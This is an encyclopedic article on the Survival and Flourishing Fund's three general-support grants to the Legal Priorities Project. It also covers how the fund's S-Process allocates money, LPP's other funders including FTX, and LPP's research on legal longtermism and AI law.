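# Survival and Flourishing Fund grants to the Legal Priorities Project

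## The Legal Priorities Project and the fund before the first grant, 2018 to early 2021

The Legal Priorities Project (LPP) was a nonprofit whose founders wanted legal research to help protect future generations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises much of the charitable giving of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, listed three grants to LPP between 2021 and 2023: $265,000 in *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021), $115,000 in *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) and $302,900 in its list for the second half of 2023 (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). All three were for general support rather than a particular project. LPP later narrowed its work to artificial intelligence and renamed itself the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI).

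### Founders and first money

The idea for the Legal Priorities Project (LPP) came up in autumn 2018 in the effective altruism group at Harvard Law School. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. Work on the project started in 2019, and LPP introduced itself on 30 August 2020 in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Its leader was Christoph Winter, a law professor at ITAM in Mexico who also had a position at Harvard. The other founders were Cullen O'Keefe, then at OpenAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI; Eric Martínez, at MIT; and Jonas Schuett, at Goethe University Frankfurt, who is listed on LawAI's current website as Jonas Freund.

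By the time of the post they had registered a tax-exempt charity in the United States, hosted a seminar at Harvard Law School and organised a first summer research fellowship. They were also considering founding a centre at a leading American or British law school within two years. But when a reader suggested approaching law graduates whose firms had delayed their start dates during the pandemic, LPP replied that it was wary of growing too much at the beginning and was limiting its search for collaborators.

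LPP began as a conversation in 2018, became a working group in 2019, and had a corporation and a public launch by the summer of 2020, so some sources give its founding year as 2019 and others as 2020. *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*, LawAI's current account of itself, describes Winter and Martínez launching LPP at Harvard Law School in 2019 with help from the other two. The EA Forum's *Legal Priorities Project* page gives 2020 as the founding year and dates the idea to 2018. Tax data suggest that the legal entity dates from 2020. The earliest filing in ProPublica's *Legal Priorities Inc*, a page of the charity's accounts, covers that year, and the net assets at the end of it, $106,111, exactly equal the year's surplus. The charity therefore almost certainly began 2020 with nothing on its books.

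LPP's first money came in two rounds from Ben Delo, co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, on the advice of Effective Giving, which advises donors. *Meet Ben Delo, the billionaire philanthropist who’s trying to stop humanity from destroying itself* (Gunther, 2019) reported that he had promised most of his fortune to protecting humanity's long-term future. LPP did not say in its launch post how much he gave. At most $156,499 of it can have reached the charity in 2020, because the tax filing lists that as the total from all donors that year. LPP spent $50,388 in 2020 and paid its officers nothing.

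Karnofsky (2019) announced in *Co-funding Partnership with Ben Delo* that Open Philanthropy, a much larger grantmaker, would fund projects jointly with Delo. According to a later note on the post, Open Philanthropy dropped the plan after Delo faced legal charges. It is unclear whether the charges cost LPP any funding. But Delo was the only donor LPP named at its launch, and it was already looking for others, with a Facebook fundraiser for that year's Giving Tuesday. SFF's first grant to LPP was more than five times what LPP spent in 2020.

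### Legal priorities research

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Its defenders reason that people who will live centuries from now matter as much as people alive today, and that there may be far more of them. Many longtermists therefore worry most about existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A pandemic that killed everyone would be the clearest example. A permanent worldwide tyranny might also count, although people would survive it.

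LPP's founders asked what this view implied for lawyers. They used the term "legal priorities research" for research into which legal questions matter most for the world's largest problems. In their scheme, scholars first decide which problems deserve legal work and then do that work. In Hear This Idea's podcast episode *Christoph Winter on the Legal Priorities Project* (2021), Winter said he wanted to start from the biggest problems in the world, rather than the biggest problems within law, and see what law could do about them. He also thought scholars could use the method without longtermism, ranking problems by some other standard, as long as they were explicit about the standard and their reasons for it.

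At its launch, LPP had picked four areas: the governance of advanced AI, synthetic biology, extreme risks from climate change, and the design of institutions. When a reader asked about nuclear war, LPP replied that it was considering nuclear security, but that it wanted areas that were highly relevant, neglected and tractable, and nuclear security might be less neglected than the others.

Neglect could also mean that people were overlooking law already in force. Winter complained on the podcast that people argue about new rules for a technology "without checking what the law currently says". His example was the law of endangerment. If a man sets fire to a house without knowing that a woman is inside, and she gets out unhurt, a court may still add to his punishment because he put her life in concrete danger. Even if the house was empty, a court may punish him for the danger because he took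 a chance on somebody being there. Winter suggested, without citing a statute, that a developer who builds transformative AI without making sure that it will not go horribly wrong might already be in the arsonist's position, even if nobody can yet say what the danger is or whom it threatens. The example illustrates the kind of work involved, since a criminal lawyer could start on the question without waiting for new legislation.

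Beyond scholarship, LPP's goals included advising on policy and supporting litigation that could reduce existential risk, according to *Legal Priorities Project*, its profile on the nonprofit jobs site Idealist. In January 2021, Winter, Schuett and colleagues set out LPP's full programme in *Legal Priorities Research*, arguing that legal scholars rarely choose their causes by importance but should.

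### A fund that pays no grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had the same concern with the very long run. It calls itself a "virtual fund": it collects applications and arranges for independent assessors to evaluate them, which helps donors decide where to give. The payments come from elsewhere, often from a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity that pays out grants on the donor's advice. In its answers to applicants, last updated in March 2026, SFF says that it is "not a grantmaking entity" and that it does not, in general, track what grantees do afterwards. "An SFF grant to LPP" is therefore shorthand for a payment of Tallinn's money to the charity Legal Priorities, Inc., in an amount the assessors recommended.

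Before SFF existed, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that supports research on existential risk, had been making grants with Tallinn's donations. It then announced that it would hand this work to other teams, and that Andrew Critch, a mathematician and BERI co-founder who had been central to the work, would oversee the change. Critch set up SFF in 2019 with Tallinn's support. Its initial funding was a grant of about $2 million from BERI, which also came from Tallinn.

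Tallinn remained the main Funder, SFF's word for a donor whose money a round distributes and who has the final say on amounts. In *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* he made a public commitment on his giving for 2020 to 2024, which covers all three LPP grants. The round that produced the first grant had a second Funder, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, but in the published list the entries under Tallinn's name total about $9.5 million and those under McCaleb's total $243,000. Tallinn also publishes a statement of his priorities, which SFF treats as guidance that the assessors may depart from.

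### How the S-Process turns opinions into amounts

SFF decides what to recommend using the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process", which Critch co-developed. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, says in the podcast *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* that he built it in close collaboration with SFF.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) opens each grant round with a call for applications. *SFF-2021-H1 Grant Round Application Announcement* set a deadline of 13 March 2021 and estimated that $9 million to $10 million would be distributed in June. Six Recommenders, who evaluate the applications, took part. Four agreed to let SFF publish their names: Habryka, Ben Hoskin, Katja Grace and Adam Marblestone.

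For each application, a Recommender supplies a marginal value function, which describes how much good each additional dollar to the applicant would do. The curve normally slopes down, because the first dollars might pay a researcher's salary and the last might sit in the bank. In 2021, a Recommender drew the curve with three settings: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would do no good, and how the line curved between those two points.

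An algorithm then lets the Recommenders take turns spending an imaginary budget. For each applicant, a Recommender has a function v(x), the value she puts on the next dollar to that applicant once it has received x dollars from all the Recommenders combined. On her turn, the algorithm allocates a small amount, $1,000 in the 2021 version, to the applicant for whom her v(x) is highest. It then updates the totals and moves on to the next Recommender.

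After seeing the results, the Recommenders meet and choose what to discuss by approval voting, in which each person may vote for as many topics as they like. They revise their curves as they change their minds, and the simulation runs again, until the inputs become final at the end of the last meeting. Meanwhile, each Funder draws a curve for every Recommender, showing how much they value deferring to that person's judgement. These curves determine how much of the budget each Recommender directs. Finally, the Funders may adjust the amounts by hand.

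In an invented example, Ann, Bob and Cy have $60,000 to recommend between two applicants, a law group and a laboratory. The Funder trusts them equally, so each directs $20,000. For simplicity, they allocate the money in steps of $10,000.

| Recommender (invented) | Value of each successive $10,000 to the law group | Value of each successive $10,000 to the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 8, 6, 4 | 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 |
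| Bob | 0, 0, 0 | 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5 |
| Cy | 1, 0, 0 | 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 |

Ann goes first and picks the law group, whose first $10,000 is worth 8 to her, compared with 6 for the laboratory's. Bob picks the laboratory. Cy does too, because the laboratory's second $10,000 is worth 8 to him and the law group's second is worth nothing. On Ann's next turn, the law group's second $10,000 is worth 6 to her and the laboratory's third is worth 4, so she picks the law group again. Bob and Cy pick the laboratory again. The law group ends with $20,000 and the laboratory with $40,000.

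Averaging the three sets of scores would have left the law group with nothing, because its first $10,000 has an average value of 3 and even the laboratory's sixth $10,000 averages about 3.3. Ann's enthusiasm alone was enough to get the law group funded, although her colleagues saw almost no merit in the application.

They could still have cut the grant by changing Ann's mind. If Bob had persuaded her that the law group had little use for a second $10,000, and she had lowered its value from 6 to 3, her second turn would have gone to the laboratory. The Funder could have got the same result by trusting Ann less. If he had let her direct $10,000, Bob $30,000 and Cy $20,000, the law group would again have received only $10,000.

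SFF intends this preference for individual enthusiasm. It says in its announcements that the S-Process generally favours things that at least one Recommender is excited to fund, and that the results do not represent the group's average opinion. A committee that needs broad agreement tends to pass over unusual applications, and a new field of legal scholarship was a fairly unusual one. However, a single Recommender's mistake can also lead to a grant under the S-Process.

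In the early 2021 round, one keen Recommender could be enough to secure a grant, but any Recommender could veto the group's public endorsement of it. SFF would then leave the grant off its published list, though a Funder could still pay for it. LPP is on that list, so none of the six Recommenders used the veto against it, but the listing doesn't show how many of them were keen on LPP.

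## The three listed grants, their amounts and the published reasons, 2021 to 2023

The Survival and Flourishing Fund keeps a master list of its recommended grants on its website. The three entries for LPP total $483,000, all from Tallinn. SFF names its rounds by half-year, so 2021-H1 is the early 2021 round.

| Round | Listed grant to LPP | Total for the round | LPP's share | Named Recommenders |
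|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021-H1 | $265,000 | $9.76 million | 2.7% | Ben Hoskin, Katja Grace, Oliver Habryka, Adam Marblestone |
| 2022-H2 | $115,000 | $9.55 million | 1.2% | Nick Hay, Alyssa Vance, Scott Garrabrant |
| 2023-H2 | $103,000 | $21.29 million | 0.5% | A separate programme, Lightspeed Grants, chose this amount |

The totals for the first two rounds are the sums of the grants that SFF announced. Both times, SFF warned that some of these grants might fall through for practical reasons.

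The first grant was the eleventh-largest of Tallinn's 27 grants in the list that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) published in 2021. It was above the median of $200,000, but four recipients got $1 million or more. SFF also recommended $171,000 for the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, a group of British politicians also concerned with people not yet born.

The second grant was less than half the size of the first and ranked 21st of 28. More than a fifth of that round's money went to the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. None of the named Recommenders appears in both rounds, so the second grant was probably a fresh judgement by different people. But two Recommenders in 2021 and three in 2022 stayed anonymous, so there may have been some overlap. By 2022, the Survival and Flourishing Fund was using asterisks to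 mark any grant that a Recommender wanted to disown publicly. It marked none that round, so no Recommender publicly objected to the LPP grant.

### Why the third entry is $103,000

Lightspeed Grants was a separate grant programme in 2023, and Tallinn was its largest funder. At his request, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) included Lightspeed's awards in its announcement for the second half of that year. The announcement lists $302,900 for LPP from Tallinn through Lightspeed, including a first tranche of $199,900, and $0 through SFF's own process. That leaves $103,000 for the second tranche, which matches the amount on the master list.

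SFF evidently left first tranches out of the master list, since other recipients' figures fit the same pattern. Lightspeed awarded $282,300 to MATS London, which trains AI safety researchers. The first tranche was $185,300, and the master list includes only the remaining $97,000. The Campaign for Responsible AI received its whole $250,000 in the first tranche and isn't on the master list for that round.

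It doesn't explain why, but the first tranches seem to have been settled earlier. SFF sometimes makes advance payments, called Speculation Grants, before a round ends. Under the 2023 announcement, a large enough Speculation Grant could replace an applicant's second Lightspeed tranche, but not the first.

Counting the whole Lightspeed award, Tallinn's grants to LPP come to $682,900, and the third is the largest. On the master list, the grants instead shrink from $265,000 to $115,000 to $103,000. The third award was also the seventh-largest that Lightspeed made, and about 3% of the programme's $9.62 million. Lightspeed awarded $404,200 to another legal project, listed as "Schnabel AI Safety Litigation".

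The $0 in SFF's own column may reflect Lightspeed's funding rather than a rejection of LPP by SFF's Recommenders. The two programmes had similar pools of applicants, and SFF wanted to avoid overfunding anyone who had applied to both, so it waited for Lightspeed's amounts and entered them into its own round. SFF's Recommenders and Funders then aimed for a total for each applicant, and SFF recommended the remainder.

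If they had wanted LPP to have $250,000, SFF would have added nothing, because Lightspeed had already awarded more than that. If they had wanted $400,000, SFF would have added $97,100. SFF did top up some other Lightspeed awards. For example, FAR AI, an AI safety nonprofit, received $472,577 through Lightspeed and another $404,000 through SFF.

If LPP applied to SFF's round, the process produced no recommendation to give it more than it already had. The Recommenders may have admired LPP and thought $302,900 was enough, or they may have seen little value in its work. LPP may also have applied only to Lightspeed. In any case, only the first two grants came out of SFF's own S-Process. The third was based on the opinion of Lightspeed's Recommenders, who were a different group.

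### No published reasons from SFF

SFF gave no reasons for any of the three grants. Its announcements explain the amounts only in general terms, as the output of the S-Process. Recommenders may publish their inputs as long as they protect applicants' privacy and the identities of anonymous colleagues, but the announcements include no argument for funding LPP from any Recommender or from Tallinn.

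The Survival and Flourishing Fund says that assessors sometimes depart from Tallinn's stated priorities, so even a perfect match between those priorities and LPP's work would not establish why LPP got the money.

The other grants on these lists give little indication of why LPP was funded. The 2022 list also includes $437,000 for the Center for Election Science, which campaigns for a different voting method, and $482,000 for Pronatalist.org. A Recommender could have backed LPP because of its work on AI, its concern for future generations or the quality of its staff.

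### The Long-Term Future Fund's case for LPP

Another funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, did publish its reasoning. It pools donations and gives them to projects meant to improve the long-run future. In spring 2021, while SFF was running the round that produced its first grant to LPP, the fund gave LPP $135,000 to hire three people. The fund's *May 2021* (2021) covers 27 grants worth about $1.65 million, of which LPP's was the third-largest.

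Daniel Eth, a guest manager at the fund, wrote the case for the grant. He understood LPP's plan to be for legal scholars to produce longtermist research that others could use to influence policymakers. He thought this was plausible but was "not completely sold on it", because he believed principled academic arguments rarely cause a government to adopt a policy, even when people cite them afterwards to justify it.

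Eth still thought the plan was worth trying if LPP carried it out well, and he expected it would. LPP had published little by then except its research agenda. He skimmed all of it and read a couple of sections closely, including those on longtermism and biological risk. He found them clear and thorough, and thought they presented unusual ideas in a way that wouldn't put off newcomers.

He also gave weight to the team's academic credentials, although he said he was usually wary of doing so. LPP's plan depended on persuading legal scholars and policymakers, and he thought both groups were more likely to take an idea seriously if it came from someone with a prestigious degree. As side benefits, he thought LPP might improve the reputation of longtermism and its staff would gain experience that could help their careers.

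LPP's lack of a track record counted partly in its favour. Eth argued that a new organisation could prove very valuable, while a failure would waste only a modest amount of money and effort. Since hardly anyone had tried this kind of work, funders would also learn something about the whole area from how LPP fared. That benefit depends on somebody checking the results, which SFF does not generally do.

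Two of the planned hires had written parts of the agenda that had impressed Eth. Suzanne Van Arsdale was the main author of the section on biological risk and was going to study dual-use research, which people could use for good or harm. Eth saw a danger that a careless paper might spread harmful information, but her section discussed this problem. Renan Araújo had helped write the section on longtermism and would work on how constitutions could protect future generations. Eth knew less about the third hire, Alfredo Parra, who would run operations, so he relied on Parra's four years of similar work elsewhere and on LPP's wish to hire him.

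Eth relied more on the people's promise than on their results, because there were almost no results to judge. SFF's Recommenders had much the same evidence that spring, and some may have reasoned the same way. But Eth was assessing a request to pay for three particular people, whereas LPP could use SFF's money as it liked.

Habryka was both one of the Long-Term Future Fund's three regular managers at the time and a Recommender in SFF's round. The fund's managers scored applications, and the report lists any recusals. It lists none for LPP, so Habryka may well have had a say in the $135,000 grant. He didn't write the case for it, though, and the report doesn't give his score. Attributing Eth's reasons to him or to SFF would be a guess.

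The two funders sometimes coordinated. When both were considering grants to David Krueger's AI safety group at Cambridge, they agreed that the first $120,000 of any SFF money for Krueger would go back to the Long-Term Future Fund. The report mentions no such deal for LPP, which apparently kept both grants in full.

### LPP's other funders

Tallinn was probably LPP's second-largest funder in these years. Going by the reported figures, the largest was the Future Fund, the longtermist grant programme of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

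| Funder | Reported grants to LPP, to 2023 | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| FTX Future Fund | Nearly $1.2 million | Unclear |
| Tallinn, through SFF and Lightspeed | $682,900 | General support |
| Open Philanthropy | $279,000 | General support and two projects |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $135,000 | Three new staff |

Open Philanthropy gave $170,000 of its total as general support. In the single sentence it published to explain the grant, it described LPP's work as legal research intended to reduce existential risks from AI and biological threats. It gave another $75,000 for a summer research fellowship in law and AI. The remaining $34,000, which Good Ventures dates to February 2023, was for research on litigation in South Asia that might advance animal rights, pandemic prevention or AI safety.

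SFF's first grant was the largest relative to LPP's size. According to ProPublica, LPP took in $750,428 in 2021 and spent $439,049. If the $265,000 arrived that year, as SFF planned, it made up 35% of LPP's income and would have covered 60% of its spending. Together with the Long-Term Future Fund's grant, it made up more than half of the year's income.

The Future Fund then reportedly gave LPP much more, nearly $1.2 million. That figure comes from the EA Forum wiki page *Institute for Law and AI*, where an editor added it in July 2022 as money that LPP had "received". The editor may have confused a grant announcement with a payment, and FTX collapsed that November, so LPP might never have got some of the money.

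LPP's accounts suggest that most of the Future Fund money arrived. On its 2022 tax return, LPP reported contributions of $1,458,617 and no unpaid pledges or grants at year-end. SFF's second grant and all of Open Philanthropy's grants total $394,000, which leaves more than $1 million from other donors. The Future Fund is the only known source large enough to account for most of that.

It is less clear whether LPP kept the money. After FTX collapsed, the managers of its bankruptcy tried to recover its charitable gifts for its creditors. *FTX examiner report*, a post on the EA Forum, quotes the court-appointed examiner's account of the effort. FTX's lawyers listed more than 1,200 donations, started with the largest, and judged that the smallest weren't worth pursuing. The bankruptcy estate had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court. LPP may have been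 one of them, since a gift of over $1 million is unlikely to have counted as small.

LPP's net assets fell by $501,853 in 2023, although it spent only $153,354 more than it took in. The remaining $348,499 could be money that LPP returned to FTX or a correction to earlier accounts, but ProPublica's summary gives no cause. A later forum post, *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, suggests that grantees should now be safe from new lawsuits. One reader thought that recipients outside the United States might still face claims under local law, but LPP's charity is American.

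SFF's second grant, of $115,000, was small next to these sums. The Legal Priorities Project (LPP) reported spending about $1.1 million in 2022, so the grant would have covered a little over five weeks. It may have been small because Recommenders knew about the Future Fund's support and thought LPP had less use for more money. They may also have been less impressed with LPP than their predecessors were, or have had stronger applicants to choose from.

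The money was for general support, so LPP could spend it on rent or salaries, unlike a grant for a conference. LPP ended 2022 with net assets of $727,798, but donors had restricted more than half of this to particular uses. The other $342,659 would have lasted less than four months at that year's rate of spending.

The Legal Priorities Project (LPP) had had little trouble finding funders until then. In its review of 2022, it counted 14 grant applications since late 2019, of which funders had approved ten in full and three in part, with one still pending. But LPP acknowledged that it relied mainly on large effective altruism funders, some of which had recently cut back, and it wanted to avoid depending on a few donors or just one.

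LPP hoped to raise at least $1.1 million in 2023 to continue its work at the same level. It received $870,664 in donations that year and earned another $92,650 from services. If both Lightspeed tranches arrived in 2023, they made up about 35% of the donations, roughly the same share as SFF's first grant had made up of LPP's income two years earlier.

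## What the Legal Priorities Project produced, 2021 to early 2023

SFF gave LPP general support, so nobody can match its money to a particular paper or event. By contrast, the Long-Term Future Fund paid for LPP to hire Renan Araújo, who soon wrote *The Rise of the Constitutional Protection of Future Generations* (2021) with Koessler. The paper traces how constitutional clauses on future people spread and what effect they had in practice.

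LPP published its research agenda several months before SFF's first grant, so SFF's grants did not contribute to it. They later helped keep LPP running while its staff tried to carry out the agenda.

### The research agenda

*Existential Advocacy* (Bliss 2024), a study of lawyers who work on existential risk, describes how LPP's staff chose what to work on. They started from a moral aim, such as improving human well-being overall. They then looked for important, neglected and tractable problems, as LPP had at its launch. Finally, they compared strategies by expected value, the good a strategy would do if it succeeded multiplied by its chance of success.

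The ranking depends heavily on guesses about probability. The agenda cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that AI has a 1 in 10 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century. Ord's figure for climate change is 1 in 1,000. On Ord's figures, even if a lawyer working on AI had only a tenth as good a chance of averting the danger as a lawyer working on climate change, the work on AI would still be worth ten times as much.

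But Bliss points out that such estimates could be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more. The agenda cautioned readers against putting too much emphasis on the precise numbers. It argued only that leading experts thought the danger from AI was likely enough to take seriously, and that lawyers had written surprisingly little about AI's long-term implications.

The Legal Priorities Project kept three of the four areas it launched with and replaced the fourth, extreme climate change, with "meta-research", which covers questions about legal research itself, such as whether to concentrate on national or international law. A summer fellow, Daniel Bertram, later wrote a chapter on climate change. LPP postponed work on space governance and animal law.

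Within each area, the authors listed projects for legal scholars to take up. For AI accidents, they asked whether strict European rules would spread around the world or countries would compete to have the weakest rules. They also asked whether lawyers' methods for balancing conflicting interests could help engineers decide which values to build into an AI system. The authors admitted that many of these projects were still too broad for a single paper.

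### Which systems an AI law should cover

One question on the list was how to define the scope of AI safety rules. Jonas Schuett, one of LPP's founders, argued that legislators should avoid relying on the term "artificial intelligence" because people use it for programs that play games, diagnose eye diseases and control fusion reactors, which pose very different risks. Its meaning also changes over time. Schuett quoted the computer scientist John McCarthy's complaint that once a system works, no one calls it AI any more.

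Schuett argued that a good legal definition must be precise, cover little that the rule isn't meant for, and survive changes in technology. He found that existing definitions of AI failed the most important of these requirements. He suggested that legislators start from the risk they want to reduce and define its sources, which could be a technique, a use or a capability. For example, a law could apply to facial recognition systems that are used for policing and rely on supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples. Such a law would not cover game-playing programs.

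A definition based on today's techniques may become outdated if engineers abandon them, and new uses will certainly appear that a list of current uses doesn't cover. Definitions based on capabilities should last longer, so Schuett favoured them for future systems that match or exceed people at most mental tasks. He thought "general intelligence" would be too vague for a statute and proposed narrower abilities, such as a system's ability to keep improving its own performance. Regulators would still need a way to test for such an ability, preferably before the system was in use.

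Schuett thought the European Commission's draft AI Act came close to his approach, because it combined a list of techniques with a list of high-risk uses. He wanted it to distinguish between the techniques, since a recruitment tool that uses simple statistics is less risky than one that uses supervised learning. LPP can claim only part of this work. Schuett thanked participants in an LPP seminar in February 2021 for their comments, but he had moved to the Centre for the Governance of AI by the time the paper was due to appear.

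### Asking legal academics about future generations

Legal longtermism is the view that the law ought to protect people in the far future. Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter wanted to find out how many legal scholars already agreed. They surveyed 516 legal academics at leading universities in the English-speaking and common-law world, according to Harris in *Paper summary*. Almost 89% were professors, and about 80% were at least somewhat liberal.

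Respondents rated, from 0 to 100, how much their country's legal system protects the welfare of various groups and how much it should. Martínez and Winter gave the main results in *Is Legal Longtermism Common Sense?* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). Respondents wanted roughly two and a half to three times as much protection for people in the far future as they thought the law provides. The gap was larger than for any other group, including animals and people in other countries. A separate survey of more than 1,000 American adults produced a similar pattern among both liberals and conservatives.

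Most of the academics (74.5%) also agreed that there are feasible, predictable legal ways to influence the world at least 100 years from now. For 1,000 years from now, 40.9% agreed, and fewer disagreed. While 84% thought the law could help with climate change, only 56% thought so for AI, the subject LPP later chose. A reviewer in the Environmental Law Institute's *Protecting Future Generations* concentrated on what the survey meant for climate action.

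Respondents wanted more protection for future people, but also for people alive today and for animals, and they did not have to say which group should get less. Harris reports that they also thought the law should protect the present generation more than future ones. So a respondent could want much better treatment for future people without accepting longtermism.

The answers also depended on the wording. Only 41% thought the law in general could help people a thousand years from now, but 55% thought environmental law could. Environmental law is part of the law, so the second figure should not be higher than the first. Harris suggests that experts underestimate the law when asked about it in the abstract. They may equally have overestimated environmental law when asked about it specifically. Martínez and Winter themselves warn that people often judge a specific claim to be more likely than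 the general claim it implies.

An opinion survey is weak evidence of what the law is. More than half of the academics surveyed thought that people living more than 100 years from now have a legal basis to sue in at least some cases. According to Harris, no court had ever let future generations sue. Harris thought that judges might be misapplying the law, or that there might be equally strong arguments on the other side. A lawyer could use the survey to find colleagues willing to support a case, but a judge would want a statute or a precedent.

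The survey is weaker still as evidence of what the law should be. Martínez and Winter called legal longtermism "a democratic mandate", although the legal academics and Americans surveyed had not voted on any actual policy or what it would require giving up. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Legal Protection for Future Generations* (2023), they went on to treat their surveys as relevant to whether legal longtermism is correct. Some philosophers do count shared intuitions as evidence, but large majorities have held moral views that later generations rejected.

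LPP was also preparing a study that would test how judges behaved rather than which laws academics liked. Martínez, Winter and Piotr Bystranowski planned to give real judges identical cases about catastrophic risks and have different groups apply different laws, to see which law led judges to act.

### The meaning of "existential risk"

Martínez and Winter's other study was about how ordinary people understand the term "existential risk". Judges tend to give a word in a statute its ordinary meaning, so a legislator who borrows a philosopher's term may end up with a law that does something other than what was intended. Martínez and Winter wanted to test the public's understanding before anyone drafted the law, which they called "ex ante ordinary meaning analysis".

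The Legal Priorities Project expected such research to help with drafting. If people stretched the term to cover any serious danger, legislators could add a list of examples or a minimum level of harm. If people assumed it covered only probable disasters, legislators could specify that unlikely ones count too.

Congress had already defined existential risk in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of December 2022, as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. That definition excludes a permanent worldwide tyranny, which LPP's could include. Because the Act defines the term, the public's understanding of "existential risk" would matter less in interpreting it than the public's understanding of the words in the definition. Even where a statute leaves the term undefined, a survey of the public can only suggest how a judge might read it, since judges also consider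 a law's purpose and context.

### Criticism of legal longtermism

One pseudonymous reader of Martínez and Winter's article on Verfassungsblog objected that nobody can foresee a law's effects well enough to say what would breach a duty to the future, so legislators can offer little more than mission statements. The reader added that moral views change, as they have on homosexuality and drugs, so people today can't assume they know what their descendants will want. In the reader's view, lawyers work out what has already happened, and only a clairvoyant could do the same for the future.

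Neither author replied on the site, but LPP's research provides some answers. Araújo and Koessler found that about a third of the constitutions in force mention future generations, usually in connection with the environment. Harris says that such protections go unenforced even in countries where they are strong. But judges can sometimes find a breach. In 2021, Germany's Constitutional Court ruled against a national climate law, citing a special duty of care for the benefit of future generations. Climate change may be an unusually easy case, because scientists can estimate the effects of emissions far better than anyone can predict the effects of AI.

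The objection about changing values is harder to answer. It is strongest against laws that would impose today's way of life on later generations, and weakest against laws that try to keep people alive. Our descendants will almost certainly prefer to exist in a world where they can act on their values, whatever those are.

Other critics were concerned about who makes decisions about existential risk. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argued that the dominant approach to studying it does not represent most people's preferences, and proposed more public deliberation. They were criticising the whole field rather than LPP. Martínez and Winter's surveys are only a partial answer, since many people who want to protect future generations may disagree with LPP about which dangers to prioritise.

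Critics in the press went further and accused the movement of diverting attention from present injustice to billionaires' fantasies. Bliss replied that these critics had a "very shallow and deeply inaccurate" view of the people involved. He had interviewed 53 people and observed LPP's work at length, and none of the advocates he met thought the world was highly likely to end soon. But he had also spent a year in residence at LPP, which counted his article among its own publications. He left open whether the critics were right about the movement's priorities.

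The advocates avoided a mass campaign because they feared it would politicise existential risk. Bliss's own concern was that this left a small group speaking for future people, who cannot object, with little public involvement.

### Papers and prizes in 2022

LPP had the equivalent of 3.6 full-time researchers in 2022. That year, publishers accepted seven of its peer-reviewed papers (two journal articles and five book chapters), and LPP added seven working papers to its series, bringing the series to 18. Based on its own experience, LPP judged its output to be much higher than that of typical legal research groups of a similar size, but it gave no figures for other groups.

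The totals somewhat overstate what LPP produced in 2022. Matthijs Maas had done most of the work on two of the book chapters before he joined LPP, and Martínez and Winter had written most of a third in 2021. Three of the working papers were winning entries from a writing competition, not the work of LPP's researchers.

For the competition, LPP asked how cost-benefit analysis could take better account of existential and catastrophic risks. American agencies use this method to compare the expected costs and benefits of a proposed rule. They usually discount later effects, which gives distant disasters little weight. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a billion dollars of damage 200 years from now counts as about $2.7 million today.

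LPP gave six prizes, worth between $2,500 and $30,000. The judges included a Harvard law professor and a retired economist from the White House office that reviews regulations. They read the entries without the authors' names and gave first prize to Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former LPP summer fellow. LPP later listed the competition among its possible mistakes, because problems with timing and coordination might have limited its impact.

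LPP also had a simpler idea for judging laws. Its "Most Important Case Hypothesis" was that most of a law's effect on society may come from how well it handles a few extreme cases. Instead of valuing every consequence, researchers could ask forecasters how much the law would change the chance of one particular disaster. LPP accepted that the idea might fail. For example, a law could score well on the disaster it was written to prevent but make another more likely.

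LPP's most specific claim about its influence on policy was that its research had informed the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations, a document that brings together states' existing obligations. It also reported praise from policymakers in several jurisdictions but did not name them.

LPP struggled to hire. It advertised three permanent senior posts and one visiting post and received 79 applications, nearly half from people at assistant-professor level or above. It made one offer, to Maas, a former LPP summer fellow. Most of the other applicants were new to LPP's priorities. The field's novelty had attracted LPP, but it also meant there were very few experienced people to recruit.

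LPP's staff also spent months debating its theory of change, meaning its account of how research would eventually reduce risk. During this time, some of them found it hard to connect their own goals to the organisation's. The staff also repeatedly postponed an updated research agenda. These delays matter when judging LPP's productivity, because even a large number of papers is of limited use if the authors aren't sure who should read them.

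### The Summer Institute and LPP's alumni

LPP ran its first Summer Institute in Oxford in September 2022, a week of talks and workshops for law and policy students and people early in their careers. It received 473 applications for 35 places. LPP noted that 113 applicants came from the world's top five law schools, but 94 of those were from Oxford. The funding arrived only in late April, which left the organisers very little time to prepare.

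LPP wanted the Institute to reach people who knew little about its ideas. Such people made up 85% of the applicants but only 40% of the participants. About 3.5% of them got a place, compared with about 30% of other applicants. LPP may have had good reasons for its choices, but most of the people it taught already knew something about longtermism.

Participants gave the week an average of 9.1 out of 10 when asked if they would recommend it. Four months later, one said they had turned down a job at a corporate law firm to look for policy work, and another had started a working group on law and AI. LPP published a selection of these answers without saying how many participants had changed nothing. It admitted it had lacked the staff to follow up more closely.

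LPP's earlier summer fellowships were smaller and gave fellows more time for research. In 2021 LPP chose 15 fellows from 148 applicants, and most worked on topics they had proposed themselves. Colin Bradley's fellowship projects led to articles in the *Yale Law Journal* and the *Stanford Law Review*, one of them about how to count people when drawing electoral districts. Both journals are prestigious, but the articles were only distantly related to existential risk. LPP decided that future fellows would choose from a set list of topics, so that decision-makers would be more likely to use the results.

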